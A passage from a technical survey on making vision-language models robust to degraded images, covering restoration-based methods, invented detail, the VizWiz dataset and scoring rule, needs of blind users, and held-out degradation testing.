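| All stages, without the semantic reward | 0.695 | 0.673 | 0.803 | 0.724 |
| Full Robust-U1 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.799 | 0.740 |

Captions gained 0.345, multiple choice 0.063 and open questions 0.080. Captions gained 0.178 of that in stages 1 and 2, which leave the network that writes the text unchanged. This suggests that restored pictures help the model describe a scene. Stage 3 added 0.167 to captions but only 0.023 to multiple choice, so much of its caption gain probably comes from style rather than better perception. This interpretation relies on the label for the second row in the paper's appendix, whereas the main text describes the same score as reasoning without access to the restored picture.

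The multiple-choice results are the clearest sign of better perception because the gain grows with the damage, as it should if restoration works. The gain is 0.018 at the lowest strength, or about three more correct answers out of roughly 164, and 0.098 at the highest, or about 16 more.

Tang and colleagues also had two stricter judges, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o, rescore the answers, which lowered Robust-U1's overall score to 0.724 and 0.712. They did not rescore Bagel's answers, so its gain over Bagel under these judges is unknown.

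With restoration switched off, the finished model scores only 0.561 on degraded images. A disrupted answer format is unlikely to be the cause, because on clean images the model scored 0.782 without restoration and 0.787 with it. After training, the model seems to depend on the restored image when the original is poor.

Results on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where caption style doesn't affect the score, support restoration. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and at the strongest degradation.

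| Benchmark | Bagel | Drop | Robust-U1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 81.92 → 78.48 | 3.44 | 84.75 → 83.18 | 1.57 |
| MMStar | 66.13 → 59.60 | 6.53 | 67.20 → 63.87 | 3.33 |
| RealWorldQA | 68.76 → 63.14 | 5.62 | 72.81 → 67.46 | 5.35 |

On average, Robust-U1 gained 2.7 points on clean images and 4.4 at the strongest degradation, which shrank the drop between the two from 5.2 to 3.4 points. Robust-R1 did not shrink the average drop on these benchmarks.

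### Cleaner pictures alone did little

The mismatch noted earlier arose in Stage 1, which raised PSNR by 6.5 dB but the R-Bench score by only 0.020, to 0.597. Stage 2 raised PSNR by just another 0.6 dB but increased the score by 0.065.

Tang and colleagues put the effect of stage 2 at about 0.13. Their scores for reinforcement learning with a single reward, 0.724 and 0.726, are identical to those of the three-stage model with one reward removed. The scores therefore seem to include the gain from the reasoning stage, which Tang and colleagues attribute to stage 2. Without that gain, the effect is smaller, but it still supports their main point that PSNR is a poor guide to how useful an image is for answering questions.

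Stage 2 also works without clean originals, though less well. One variant, which rewarded the model for how well the restored picture matched a caption, scored 0.623 on R-Bench. The paper reports this as a gain of 0.046 over supervised restoration, but that is the gain over untrained Bagel, which scored 0.577. Supervised restoration scored 0.597, so the gain over it is 0.026.

### Do pixel-level targets help or constrain?

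The two teams reach opposite conclusions about pixel-level supervision. Hao and colleagues argue that it constrains the generator. After they dropped it and rewarded only answers, format and the restoration decision, the restored pictures scored better on three measures of visual quality, and accuracy at the highest severity rose by 1.9 points. Tang and colleagues find that the SSIM reward helps. Without it, the overall R-Bench score fell by 0.014 and the multiple-choice score by 0.020, or about ten questions out of 495. Captioning did not get worse, and the team suggests that too much emphasis on pixels may limit semantic richness.

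Neither experiment settles the question. In its second stage, CLEAR drops the image losses, adds the answer reward and trains on new examples, so any of these changes could explain the improvement. No version of CLEAR keeps a pixel target during reinforcement learning. The three quality measures don't compare the restored image with the clean one, so an invented but sharp license plate would score well. In Robust-U1, no version uses answers to train the generator during stage 2, and a difference of ten questions between single training runs could be due to chance.

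The results are compatible if pixel targets help a model learn to restore images but are not enough to teach it which details matter. CLEAR itself relies on a clean-image target in its supervised stage. A pixel target also discourages the generator from painting in whichever answer is most common, a benefit that accuracy scores can miss. To settle the question, researchers could train separate versions of the same supervised model with a reward for the answer, the picture or both, and compare their accuracy and invented detail.

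### Invented content

*Hallucination Score* (2025) shows examples of models inventing detail when they enlarge and sharpen small images. In one, a model replaced a dog portrait and a photograph of two people in the scene with different pictures and changed the book spines. In another, a model added imaginary signs to a window. *HalluGen* (2025) warns that such errors are especially harmful in medical imaging, industrial inspection and remote sensing, where people may act on the false detail.

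Making restored pictures look more realistic does not remove the problem. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) prove that a restorer whose output looks perfectly natural has at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem. For a simple parallel, take the traffic light, with red as 1 and green as 0, both equally likely given the degraded picture. A restorer that outputs the average, 0.5, always has a squared error of 0.25. One that outputs a natural-looking red or green lamp at random is wrong half the time, with an error of 1, so its average squared error is 0.5.

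Tang and colleagues measured the effect on answers. They asked the same R-Bench questions about the restored picture and about the clean original and compared the results, in percent of questions:

| Restored by | Same answer | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Wrong in different ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 74.2 | 15.6 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| Stage 1 only | 86.7 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Robust-U1 | 92.3 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

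Accuracy is a net 3.3 points lower with Robust-U1's restored pictures than with clean ones, and 13.5 points lower with Bagel's. But the analysis does not count invented details, and an answer can also go wrong because the restored picture is still blurred. The analysis also does not show how often restoration makes the model wrong on a question it would have answered correctly from the degraded picture, which is the risk of adding restoration.

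The user study has a similar gap. Twenty-five participants compared restorations by Bagel and Robust-U1 and judged Robust-U1's more faithful to the scene in 92.3 percent of cases. They saw the degraded image but not the clean one, so they could not tell whether a plausible detail had been invented.

CLEAR normally doesn't decode the restored latent into an image, so users can't inspect the restoration. Hao and colleagues describe one failure in which heavy compression had destroyed the logo on a laptop. After restoration, the model wrote that the brand could be Dell or HP and answered "Dell", but the laptop was an HP. The reward encourages such guesses because a guess sometimes earns credit for correctness, while an admission of doubt never does. Giving partial credit for "I can't tell" on unreadable images would reduce that incentive.

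*HalluGen* generates false image details of a chosen type, location and strength, and uses them to train detectors that don't need the clean original. A system could use such a detector to check a restored image for false details before relying on the image.

### Delay and training cost

Robust-U1 takes 55 seconds per answer when it restores every image and 1.8 seconds when it restores none. Restoring only when a detector finds damage cuts the time to 24.6 seconds but lowers the R-Bench score from 0.740 to 0.708. If the detector takes almost no time, these figures imply that it triggered restoration for about 43 percent of the images. Restoring clean images does not lower accuracy on them, so the main reason to skip them is speed.

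CLEAR adds much less delay than Robust-U1. One restoration takes 5.2 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, but the model restores only some images. Multiplying 5.2 seconds by the share of images restored gives an average added time per question of about 0.3 seconds at low severity and 1.9 at high severity. The two methods' times are not directly comparable, because the hardware differs and Robust-U1 uses 50 steps while CLEAR uses 30.

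Training Robust-U1 took about 2,144 hours on L20 graphics processors. Stage 1 took 1,920 of those hours but raised the R-Bench score by only 0.020. The later stages build on Stage 1, but Tang and colleagues did not test how much Stage 1 training those stages need. Hao and colleagues used eight A100 processors and did not report the training hours.

Running fewer generation steps is the simplest way to save time when using the model. At the highest severity, CLEAR scores 63.68 with 10 steps (1.8 seconds per restoration), 64.53 with 20 (3.5 seconds) and 65.04 with 50 (8.7 seconds). Going from 30 steps to 20 saves a third of the restoration time and lowers the score by less than half a point.

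## Training on real low-quality photographs

Almost every method described so far trains models on clean images that software has degraded. Developers can also train on photographs that were poor when taken. The best-documented source is blind people, who photograph things to find out what they are and can't check how the picture came out.

### How real photographs differ from synthetic ones

For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), Chiu, Zhao and Gurari had five crowd workers examine each of 39,181 photographs that blind people had taken with VizWiz, a phone app that sent pictures to sighted helpers. Each worker either described the picture in a sentence or marked it as too poor to recognize, and also ticked any of six faults they saw. A label counted if at least two of the five workers chose it.

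| Fault | Share of photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6 |
| Blur | 41.0 |
| Needs rotating | 17.5 |
| Too dark | 5.6 |
| Too bright | 5.3 |
| Something blocks the view | 3.6 |

These shares add up to 129 percent, so faults often occur together. Chiu and colleagues measure how strongly fault A goes with fault B by

I(A, B) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] / P(B).

The value for "too bright" and "too dark" is 0.73. Since 5.6 percent of all photographs are too dark, a photograph that is too bright is about 4 percentage points more likely than photographs overall to also be too dark. A software generator that picks one brightness change per image never produces this combination.

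Bad framing is the most common fault, but the main synthetic recipes don't include it. Tang and colleagues and Hao and colleagues use 16 operations for training, and none imitates a badly aimed camera. A badly framed photograph can be sharp and still leave out the label that the person asked about.

Workers could not recognize the content of 14.8 percent of the photographs. The share was just over 40 percent when the picture was too dark, too bright or blocked, but only 8.3 percent when it needed rotating. Chiu and colleagues also ran five automatic quality scorers on the photographs, including some trained on artificially distorted pictures. Recognizable and unrecognizable photographs got similar scores. A classifier trained on the workers' labels found 75 percent of the unrecognizable ones. Developers who use a quality detector to decide when to restore an image therefore need to test the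 detector on real photographs.

Real photographs also differ in what they show. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP on object recognition. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on pictures by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web, and the gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points across versions. They then estimated how much each fault lowers accuracy when everything else stays the same. Their two datasets were ORBIT, which consists of 3,822 videos in which 67 blind and low-vision people filmed 486 objects, and a set of 8,900 VizWiz photographs.

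| Fault | Points lost, ORBIT | Points lost, VizWiz photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 11 | 1 |
| Unusual viewpoint | 9 | 8 |
| Blocked view | 9 | 14 |
| Poor lighting | 23 | 8 |

Part of the overall gap comes from which objects are photographed, not from image quality. On ORBIT, CLIP recognized 58.9 percent of everyday objects but only 41.8 percent of objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays. Captions in three large web datasets mention these assistive objects 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones, and blurring ordinary web pictures won't teach a model to recognize them.

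Developers can use real low-quality photographs for instruction tuning if someone supplies the answers. Because these photographs have no clean copies, developers can't use them for clean-teacher distillation, to train a restoration model on matched pairs, or to measure how much performance drops between clean and degraded versions.

### VizWiz and its ten answers

*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset for answering questions about images, built from the archive of the VizWiz app. The app launched in 2011 and let users take a picture and record a spoken question. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions, and users agreed to share 48,169 of them anonymously.

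The team replaced the voice recordings with transcripts and stripped hidden data, such as location, from the image files. It also dropped 7,477 questions whose recordings contained fewer than two words. Crowd workers and then two experts removed another 7,319, mainly because the pictures showed private details such as faces, addressed mail or prescriptions. The experts also rejected 578 low-quality pictures because image processing might reveal private details in them, so the published photographs are probably slightly better in quality than those the app received. The published dataset has 31,173 questions, with 20,000 for training, 3,173 for validation and 8,000 for testing.

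For each question, ten new crowd workers wrote a brief answer. They were told to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor and "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.6 percent of the questions, at least half of the workers gave one of these replies.

Poor image quality explains only some of the unanswerable questions. Chiu and colleagues found that 30.2 percent of them had an unrecognizable photograph. For the rest, workers could tell what the photograph showed but could not find the answer in it, often because the relevant part was outside the frame.

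### How the scoring rule works

A model's answer to a question scores

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

*Visual Question Answering and Dialog*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Colorado Boulder, includes an example question about which side of a room the toilet is on. Seven people answered "right", and one each answered "left", "right side" and "center". "Right" scores 1, but "right side", which means the same thing, scores 0.33, the same as the wrong answer "left".

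The rule also gives a model credit for declining to answer. In Hugging Face's *VizWiz VQA*, a copy of the dataset's validation questions, one person asks "Can you tell me what this medicine is please?" At least three workers wrote "night time", so that answer scores 1. At least two wrote "unanswerable", so a model that declines scores at least 0.67, even though other workers could read the package. The most useful reply, "night time cold medicine", scores only 0.33 if only one worker wrote it.

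A model that replied "unanswerable" to every question would score at least 28.6 percent, if "unsuitable image" counts as the same answer.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Gurari and colleagues tested three models trained on the ordinary photographs in VQAv2. Without further training, all three scored between 13 and 15 percent on VizWiz, about half of what a model would get by refusing every question. The table shows results for the model that scored highest after fine-tuning. The last column shows each gain multiplied by the share of questions of that type.

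| Correct answer | Share of questions (%) | Before (%) | After (%) | Contribution to the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.8 | 58.2 | 66.9 | 0.4 |
| Number | 1.7 | 7.1 | 22.0 | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | 34.6 | 6.0 | 77.6 | 24.8 |
| Anything else | 58.9 | 14.3 | 29.4 | 8.9 |
| All questions | 100 | 13.4 | 47.5 | 34 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain came from learning to reply "unanswerable". On the questions that had an answer, accuracy rose from about 17 to 32 percent, partly because fine-tuning expanded the model's vocabulary. These older models chose from a fixed list of 3,000 answers, and the original list included only 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers. Adding the missing answers could raise accuracy even if the model had not become better at reading blurred pictures.

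Training on VizWiz also carried over poorly to ordinary photographs. Models fine-tuned on VizWiz or trained only on it scored between 21.8 and 31.8 percent on VQAv2, far below models trained on VQAv2. The models' VizWiz-style answers, including frequent refusals, probably explain much of the gap.

Recent models can write any answer, so the vocabulary problem is smaller, but published results still do not show whether models see better or have only learned patterns in the dataset. *Leveraging Large Vision-Language Models for Visual Question Answering in VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Le, Nguyen-Mau and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning four open models with LoRA and a variant of it for the 2024 VizWiz challenge. The team added counting questions from an ordinary dataset to improve answers about numbers. They prompted the models to answer with a single word or phrase, or with "unanswerable"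 when the information was insufficient.

| Fine-tuned model | VizWiz accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.8 |
| 33 models, most common answer | 76.0 |

Le and colleagues give no scores for the models before fine-tuning. A results tracker, Wizwand's *Open-Ended Visual Question Answering on VizWiz (val)*, lists 54.3 percent for the unmodified 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. That would make the gain roughly 16 points, though the two scores come from different test questions and possibly different model sizes. Newer models do not score higher before fine-tuning. In Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on VizWiz (val-lite)*, which covers fewer questions, the best unmodified Qwen2.5-VL scored 53.7 percent in February 2026 and InternVL3 scored 47.0. These models are generally much stronger than LLaVA-1.5, so their low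 scores suggest that wording and the willingness to refuse affect the results a great deal.

The accuracy of the ensemble of 33 models is slightly above the 75 percent that Gurari and colleagues measured for people by scoring each worker's answer against the other nine. That doesn't mean the ensemble interprets images better than people do, because it outputs the most common answer among its models, and a scoring rule based on agreement favors common answers.

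The VizWiz Grand Challenge continues, with a workshop scheduled for June 2026 that covers videos as well as images (Gurari and Prasad, 2026). However, there appears to be no published experiment that trains a current model on VizWiz and tests it on both other poor photographs and ordinary ones. Such an experiment should score answerable questions separately and report how often the model refuses when most workers could answer. For the matched baseline, which can't use clean copies, it can use the sharp, well-framed photographs in VizWiz, which come from the same app with the same kinds of questions and answers. If a model trained on the poor photographs beats one trained on an equal number of good ones, the difference comes from the poor image quality.

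A few photographs can also help without changing the model's weights. Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP five example pictures of each object, averaged their vectors and matched each test picture to the object with the closest average. Accuracy on assistive objects rose from 41.8 to 86.2 percent when the object appeared alone, and from 25.8 to 54.5 percent in cluttered scenes. The examples probably show the same physical objects as the test pictures, so the method suits an app that learns a user's belongings, but the results are weak evidence of general robustness.

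### Product captions with real faults

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurement of how real faults affect recent models. They selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products, 729 without faults and 1,130 in which at least four of the five crowd workers had noticed the same fault. Four researchers identified the product, brand and variety in each picture and discarded any they were unsure about. They then judged 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them. A caption that identified Coke Zero as Diet Coke counted as wrong.

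The table shows the share of products that each model identified correctly, in percent.

| Faults | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Framing | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
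| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| All three | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| All photographs with faults | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

Almost 60 percent of the faulty photographs had more than one fault, so tests that apply one corruption at a time don't represent most of them. All four models have more than the 3 to 8 billion parameters common in training experiments, and newer models may do better.

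People could identify every product, so most of the lost accuracy should be recoverable. However, the researchers, unlike the models, could read the crowd workers' captions and search for the product online. The faulty and good photographs also show different products, and some of those in the faulty photographs may be harder to identify.

Blur lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 20 points here, but it lowered CLIP's by only 1 point on VizWiz photographs. CLIP only had to name a general category of object, while the captions had to include the variety, which often appears in small print. Molmo's result on rotated pictures suggests an easier fix, because software can rotate any training picture by any angle without making its label invalid.

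### What blind and low-vision people said

Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use AI tools to describe images. Most said they needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted, and two thirds of those who answered called taking a good photograph the hardest part. The most common error they reported was a caption that was accurate but left out something essential, such as the flavor of a yogurt or the color name of a lipstick.

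Participants worried about plausible errors because they are hard to notice. One participant's tool had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. More than 45 percent mostly relied on AI to read medication labels, and more than half rarely or never checked a product caption with a sighted person. When privacy from other people mattered most, 56 percent mainly used AI, often to avoid embarrassment.

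The tools' advice about photographs got mixed reviews. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to help users bring a barcode into view, and 14 people praised this feature while 27 had mixed or bad experiences with it. On average, participants were between slightly and somewhat confident that they knew why a photograph had failed. One wrote that it isn't enough to say that a photograph is poor, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it".

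In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a description useful for walking. Six blind and low-vision participants rated descriptions of street and indoor scenes in two rounds. They preferred a short overview followed by details, including directions and distances in meters or steps, to general warnings to watch out for cars. They disagreed about how long a description should be. Then 25 sighted people rated about 2,500 descriptions on criteria derived from these preferences, including accuracy of direction and distance.

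Their study reveals little about poor photographs because they deliberately chose clear scenes. They argue that the degraded pictures in datasets like VizWiz do not reflect modern cameras. That is a fair objection, since the VizWiz app launched in 2011 and newer phones produce less noise and handle dim light better. But better sensors do not correct poor framing. Nine participants in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) still found framing difficult. *VisAssist*, a set of 13,413 videos by visually impaired people, also contains unusual framing, motion blur and missing information. *VIABench* adds 46.9 hours of video from blind and visually impaired people and reports that current models still struggle to help them.

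Two thirds of VizWiz answers are one word long, so a model trained to imitate them may score higher but become less useful to the people who took the pictures. Both the survey and the guidance study raise this problem.

### Mixing real and synthetic images

Real low-quality photographs have realistic faults and subjects, while synthetic ones have clean copies, reliable answers and adjustable severity. Garg and colleagues suggest combining these advantages by degrading good photographs taken by blind people, then testing on the poor ones. Chiu and colleagues found bad framing in more than half of the pictures, blur in about 40 percent and darkness in only 6 percent. The software that degrades the photographs can match these frequencies, and it should also combine faults in the same picture.

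Massiceti and colleagues propose, but did not test, degrading images to match the flaws in each user's photos. If someone's pictures tend to be blurred, an app could blur the example pictures it uses to recognize that person's belongings.

A developer with only a few thousand labelled low-quality photographs may do better to keep most of them for testing. Synthetic images can replace them more easily in training than in evaluation, which is meant to measure how well the model handles real damage. A developer with more data can find the best mixture of real and synthetic images by training on the same number of examples with different shares of real photographs and comparing the results on real ones.

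Unrecognizable photographs add little to caption training. Chiu and colleagues trained two captioning models with and without them. One model's CIDEr score was 43.6 either way, and the other's was 32.4 with them and 32.5 without. Removing the same number of photographs at random lowered the scores to 41.9 and 30.4. Developers can therefore leave unrecognizable photographs out of caption training and use them to teach the model when to decline.

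### Who should write the labels

VizWiz workers saw only the photograph, so their answers depend on what it shows. Synthetic degradation, by contrast, can leave an image with an answer it no longer supports. But workers differ in how hard they try. In Chiu and colleagues' study, they spent an average of 47 seconds on each image, and 3.9 percent of the photographs labeled "no faults" were also labeled "unrecognizable." If a worker labels a readable photograph as unreadable, the model learns to make the same mistake.

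Careful labelling is slow. In Garg and colleagues' study, four researchers spent more than three months labelling the faulty photographs and still could not reliably record ingredients or expiration dates.

The person who took a picture often knows what it shows. In ORBIT, users filmed objects they could name, so the names are reliable even when the video is poor, but a particular frame may not show enough to identify the object. Collecting labels from viewers as well as the owner solves this. If the owner says "kidney beans" and several viewers agree, the picture is readable and suitable for training the model to name the product. If no viewer can name the product, the picture can be used to train the model to ask for another one.

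### Teaching the model to ask for a better picture

A model that outputs "unanswerable" avoids a false answer but gives the user no guidance on what to do next. Chiu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a question was unanswerable and whether the picture was unrecognizable. An app can use both predictions to tell a user whether to take a clearer picture or point the camera somewhere else.

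How readily the model should ask depends on the harm of a wrong answer. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is right, h the harm of a wrong answer measured in extra photographs, and s the chance that a new photograph succeeds. A user then needs 1/s new photographs on average, and answering at once is better when

(1 − q)·h < 1/s, or q > 1 − 1/(s·h).

If naming the wrong soup flavor is as bad as taking four more photographs (h = 4), and half of all new attempts succeed (s = 0.5), the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. For a medicine with h = 100, it should be 98 percent sure. Good advice raises s, which makes asking for another photograph more worthwhile. A wrong answer about medicine lowers the VizWiz score as much as a wrong answer about soup.

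The existing labels are enough to write some of this advice. For a dark photograph, the training answer could be "The picture is too dark. Turn on a light and try again." The labels for bad framing do not record which way to move the camera, but synthetic images can supply the direction. If software cuts off the left half of a soup can, the right advice is to point the camera further left. Tests on real photographs can then show whether the model gives useful advice outside the training set.

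Advice about a photograph works best while the user is still holding the camera. In *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022), 12 blind participants used an app that immediately reported whether a photograph was blurred, cut off the object or included the user's hand. The researchers judged the app promising, but mistakes in its reports affected how much participants trusted it. Several people in Garg and colleagues' survey also asked for help with framing and lighting before taking a picture.

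When a photograph is too poor for a full answer, the model can state only the part it can read. A11y Paradise, an accessibility site, lists this approach, called partial abstention, among the lessons of Garg and colleagues' study. For a blurred can, the answer might be "Great Value beans. I can't read which kind, so hold the can closer to the camera." Training such answers requires separate labels for the product, brand and variety, with a note of which ones the photograph supports.

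## Testing on degradations left out of training

Software can't fully imitate the faults in real photographs, so every model in use encounters damage that was absent from its training. Better performance on the training degradations doesn't show how well the model handles that damage. To find out, a developer has to leave some degradations out of training and then test on them.

### How to run the test

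1. List the degradation types and group them into families by their effect on the picture.
2. Train the model with every type, and train a matched baseline on clean images.
3. Train the model again without one type, such as motion blur, and test it on that type.
4. Train it again without any kind of blur, and test it on motion blur once more.
5. Test the model from step 2 and the baseline on real photographs.

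Steps 2 to 4 use the same motion-blurred pictures and questions. Comparing the gain on a held-out type of damage with the gain on a different, trained type would be misleading, because some types are easier to repair. CLEAR, for example, trained on both motion blur and graffiti but gained twice as much on motion blur.

In this invented example, the baseline and all the trained models score 75 percent on clean images.

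| Types in training | Test images | Baseline | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | motion blur | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| All except motion blur | motion blur | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| All except blur | motion blur | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| All | real blurred photographs | 55 | 56 | 1 |

A study that ran only the first test would report a gain of 8 points. Most of that gain remains when motion blur is left out of training, because lens blur removes similar detail and can substitute for it. When all blur is left out, the gain falls to 2 points, which is the best estimate of the gain on damage the developer did not anticipate. On real photographs the gain is 1 point. If the test has 1,000 questions, and training fixed 60 answers and broke 50, the standard error is √110/1,000, or about 1 point, so the gain could be zero.

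Real photographs differ from synthetic ones in subject and framing as well as in their degradation, so a low score on them could come from any of these differences. If the gain holds in synthetic steps 3 and 4 but disappears on real photographs, the simulated damage may be unrealistic, or the photographs may no longer contain the answers.

Holding out a whole family of degradations can leave similar ones in training, because the usual families group degradations by source. MMD-Bench puts motion blur and lens blur under "capture" but atmospheric turbulence, which also blurs images, under "environmental". A model trained on every family except capture is therefore still trained on a kind of blur. In ImageNet-C, fog belongs to the weather family and low contrast to the digital one, but both flatten broad differences in brightness, so a test that holds out fog should hold out low contrast too.

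The developer must also not use the held-out type for any other decision, such as choosing the learning rate, the severity range or the best saved version of the model. If a generator chains degradations to make the training images, none of the chains can include the held-out type. It can appear in the starting model's original training, which probably included some blurred web pictures, because the matched baseline starts from the same model.

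With 16 degradation types in four families, leaving out one type at a time takes 16 extra training runs, and leaving out one family at a time takes four. The four family runs still leave out every type once, so they are the better choice when compute is limited.

### What image classifiers showed

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing scores 6.25 percent. They trained separate copies of the same convolutional network from scratch on either a single kind of distortion, uniform noise plus one other kind, or all kinds but one. Each training picture had one distortion, at a strength drawn from the levels used in the tests.

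The networks beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on and did very badly on other distortions. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. People see the two as similar, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise.

This is close to a worst case for a multimodal model, because the networks were trained from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet, whereas CLIP's encoder has already learned from hundreds of millions of varied pictures. The design is still in use. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) takes its pictures and human answers from Geirhos and colleagues, and again tests networks trained on a single distortion across all the others.

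Training on one kind of damage can also make a network worse on another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why training with Gaussian noise helped classifiers on noise and many kinds of blur but hurt them on fog and low contrast. Adversarial training had the same side effect, cutting accuracy on the strongest contrast reduction from 85.66 to 55.29 percent in earlier experiments that they cite.

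Their explanation uses spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and the high frequencies are edges, texture and small print. For a degradation d, they measure the share of the change that falls in the high frequencies:

h = ‖H(d(x) − x)‖² / ‖d(x) − x‖²,

where H keeps only the high frequencies. Take just two neighboring pixels. Fog that brightens both by 0.2 changes their average but not the difference between them, so h is 0. Noise that adds 0.1 to one and takes 0.1 from the other changes only the difference, so h is 1. Real noise spreads over all frequencies, and real fog has some texture, so both fall between these extremes.

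Training with noise makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, which stops being useful when fog changes the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise of a fixed total size at chosen frequencies. When the noise occupied only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained with noise or adversarial examples. With high-frequency noise, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one.

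The frequency account does not predict everything. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency disturbances, but its accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. This may be because fog also fades the scene behind it, which added noise does not imitate. A developer therefore can't replace a held-out test with a calculation of how similar two degradations are. Varied training did better in the same study, where AutoAugment, a set of many different image operations chosen for clean accuracy, improved results on nearly all the corruptions.

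An average over corruption types can hide this kind of specialization. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) tests a method that adds noise to one patch of each training picture. This method and a classifier trained partly on pictures repainted in the styles of artworks both have a mean corruption error of 69.3 on ImageNet-C. When the noise types are left out of the average, the patch method's error rises to 71.8 and the other classifier's to 69.9. The tie depended on the noise types, which resemble the noise added in the patch method's training.

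In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues tested classifiers on the standard ImageNet-C corruptions and on a set of dissimilar corruptions from Mintun and colleagues. The table shows a small convolutional classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent. Random erasing blanks out part of a picture, Mixup and CutMix blend two pictures, and TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each picture.

| Training | Clean | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
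|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.4 | 48.1 | 46.7 |
| Random erasing | 80.3 | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| Random erasing and noise | 79.0 | 62.4 | 55.9 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 82.2 | 53.0 | 58.1 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 81.8 | 71.2 | 61.3 |

Adding noise to random erasing gained 13.6 points on the standard corruptions and 3.6 on the dissimilar ones. Siedel and colleagues kept the exact noise types in both test sets out of training, so both gains were on held-out types. But the standard set contains other types of noise from the same family, and most of the 13.6-point gain depended on them. The invented example shows the same pattern, with the gain shrinking less when one type is left out of training than when its whole family is.

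The choice of test corruptions can also reverse a ranking. Random erasing with noise beats Mixup and CutMix by 9.4 points on the standard corruptions but trails them by 2.2 on the dissimilar ones. Each figure is the best of three runs and so slightly inflated, but a 9-point lead is too large to result from picking the best run.

Even the best methods carry over only partly to degradations left out of training. On TinyImageNet, Siedel and colleagues' combination of computer-generated pictures, repainting and TrivialAugment raised accuracy by 24.6 points on the standard corruptions, 13.7 on dissimilar ones and 11.1 on clean images. Most of the gain on dissimilar corruptions may therefore be general improvement.

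### What the multimodal studies trained and tested on

The table compares the degradations used in training and testing. All of the tests use new images and questions, even when the degradations also appeared in training.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, from Hao and colleagues | 16 types, three severities | MMD-Bench: 16 types, three severities | complete |
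| | | R-Bench: 33 types | partial |
| Robust-R1, from Tang and colleagues | 16 types, several per image | three benchmarks with synthetic damage | apparently complete |
| | | R-Bench | partial |
| Robust-U1, from Tang and colleagues | ImageNet-C, then Robust-R1's data | the same kinds of test as Robust-R1 | apparently complete on synthetic damage, partial on R-Bench |
| SpaceDG, from Zhou and colleagues | nine types | the same nine types in other rooms | complete |
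| RobustVisRAG, from Chen | 12 types, five levels | pages with synthetic damage | probably large |
| | | photographs of printed pages | none, if no such photographs were in training |
| Latent denoising, from Parikh and colleagues | no degraded images | 19 types in four families, VizWiz photographs | none |
| Self-captioning, from Ryan and colleagues | no degraded images | three types of noise | none |
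| Attack-resistant encoders, from Malik and colleagues | attacked images | 15 ImageNet-C types | none |

MMD-Bench covers only damage that CLEAR was trained on, so the evidence that the model generalizes comes from R-Bench. R-Bench is a fair test of new images and a new generator, but a separately built benchmark can still contain types of damage used in training.

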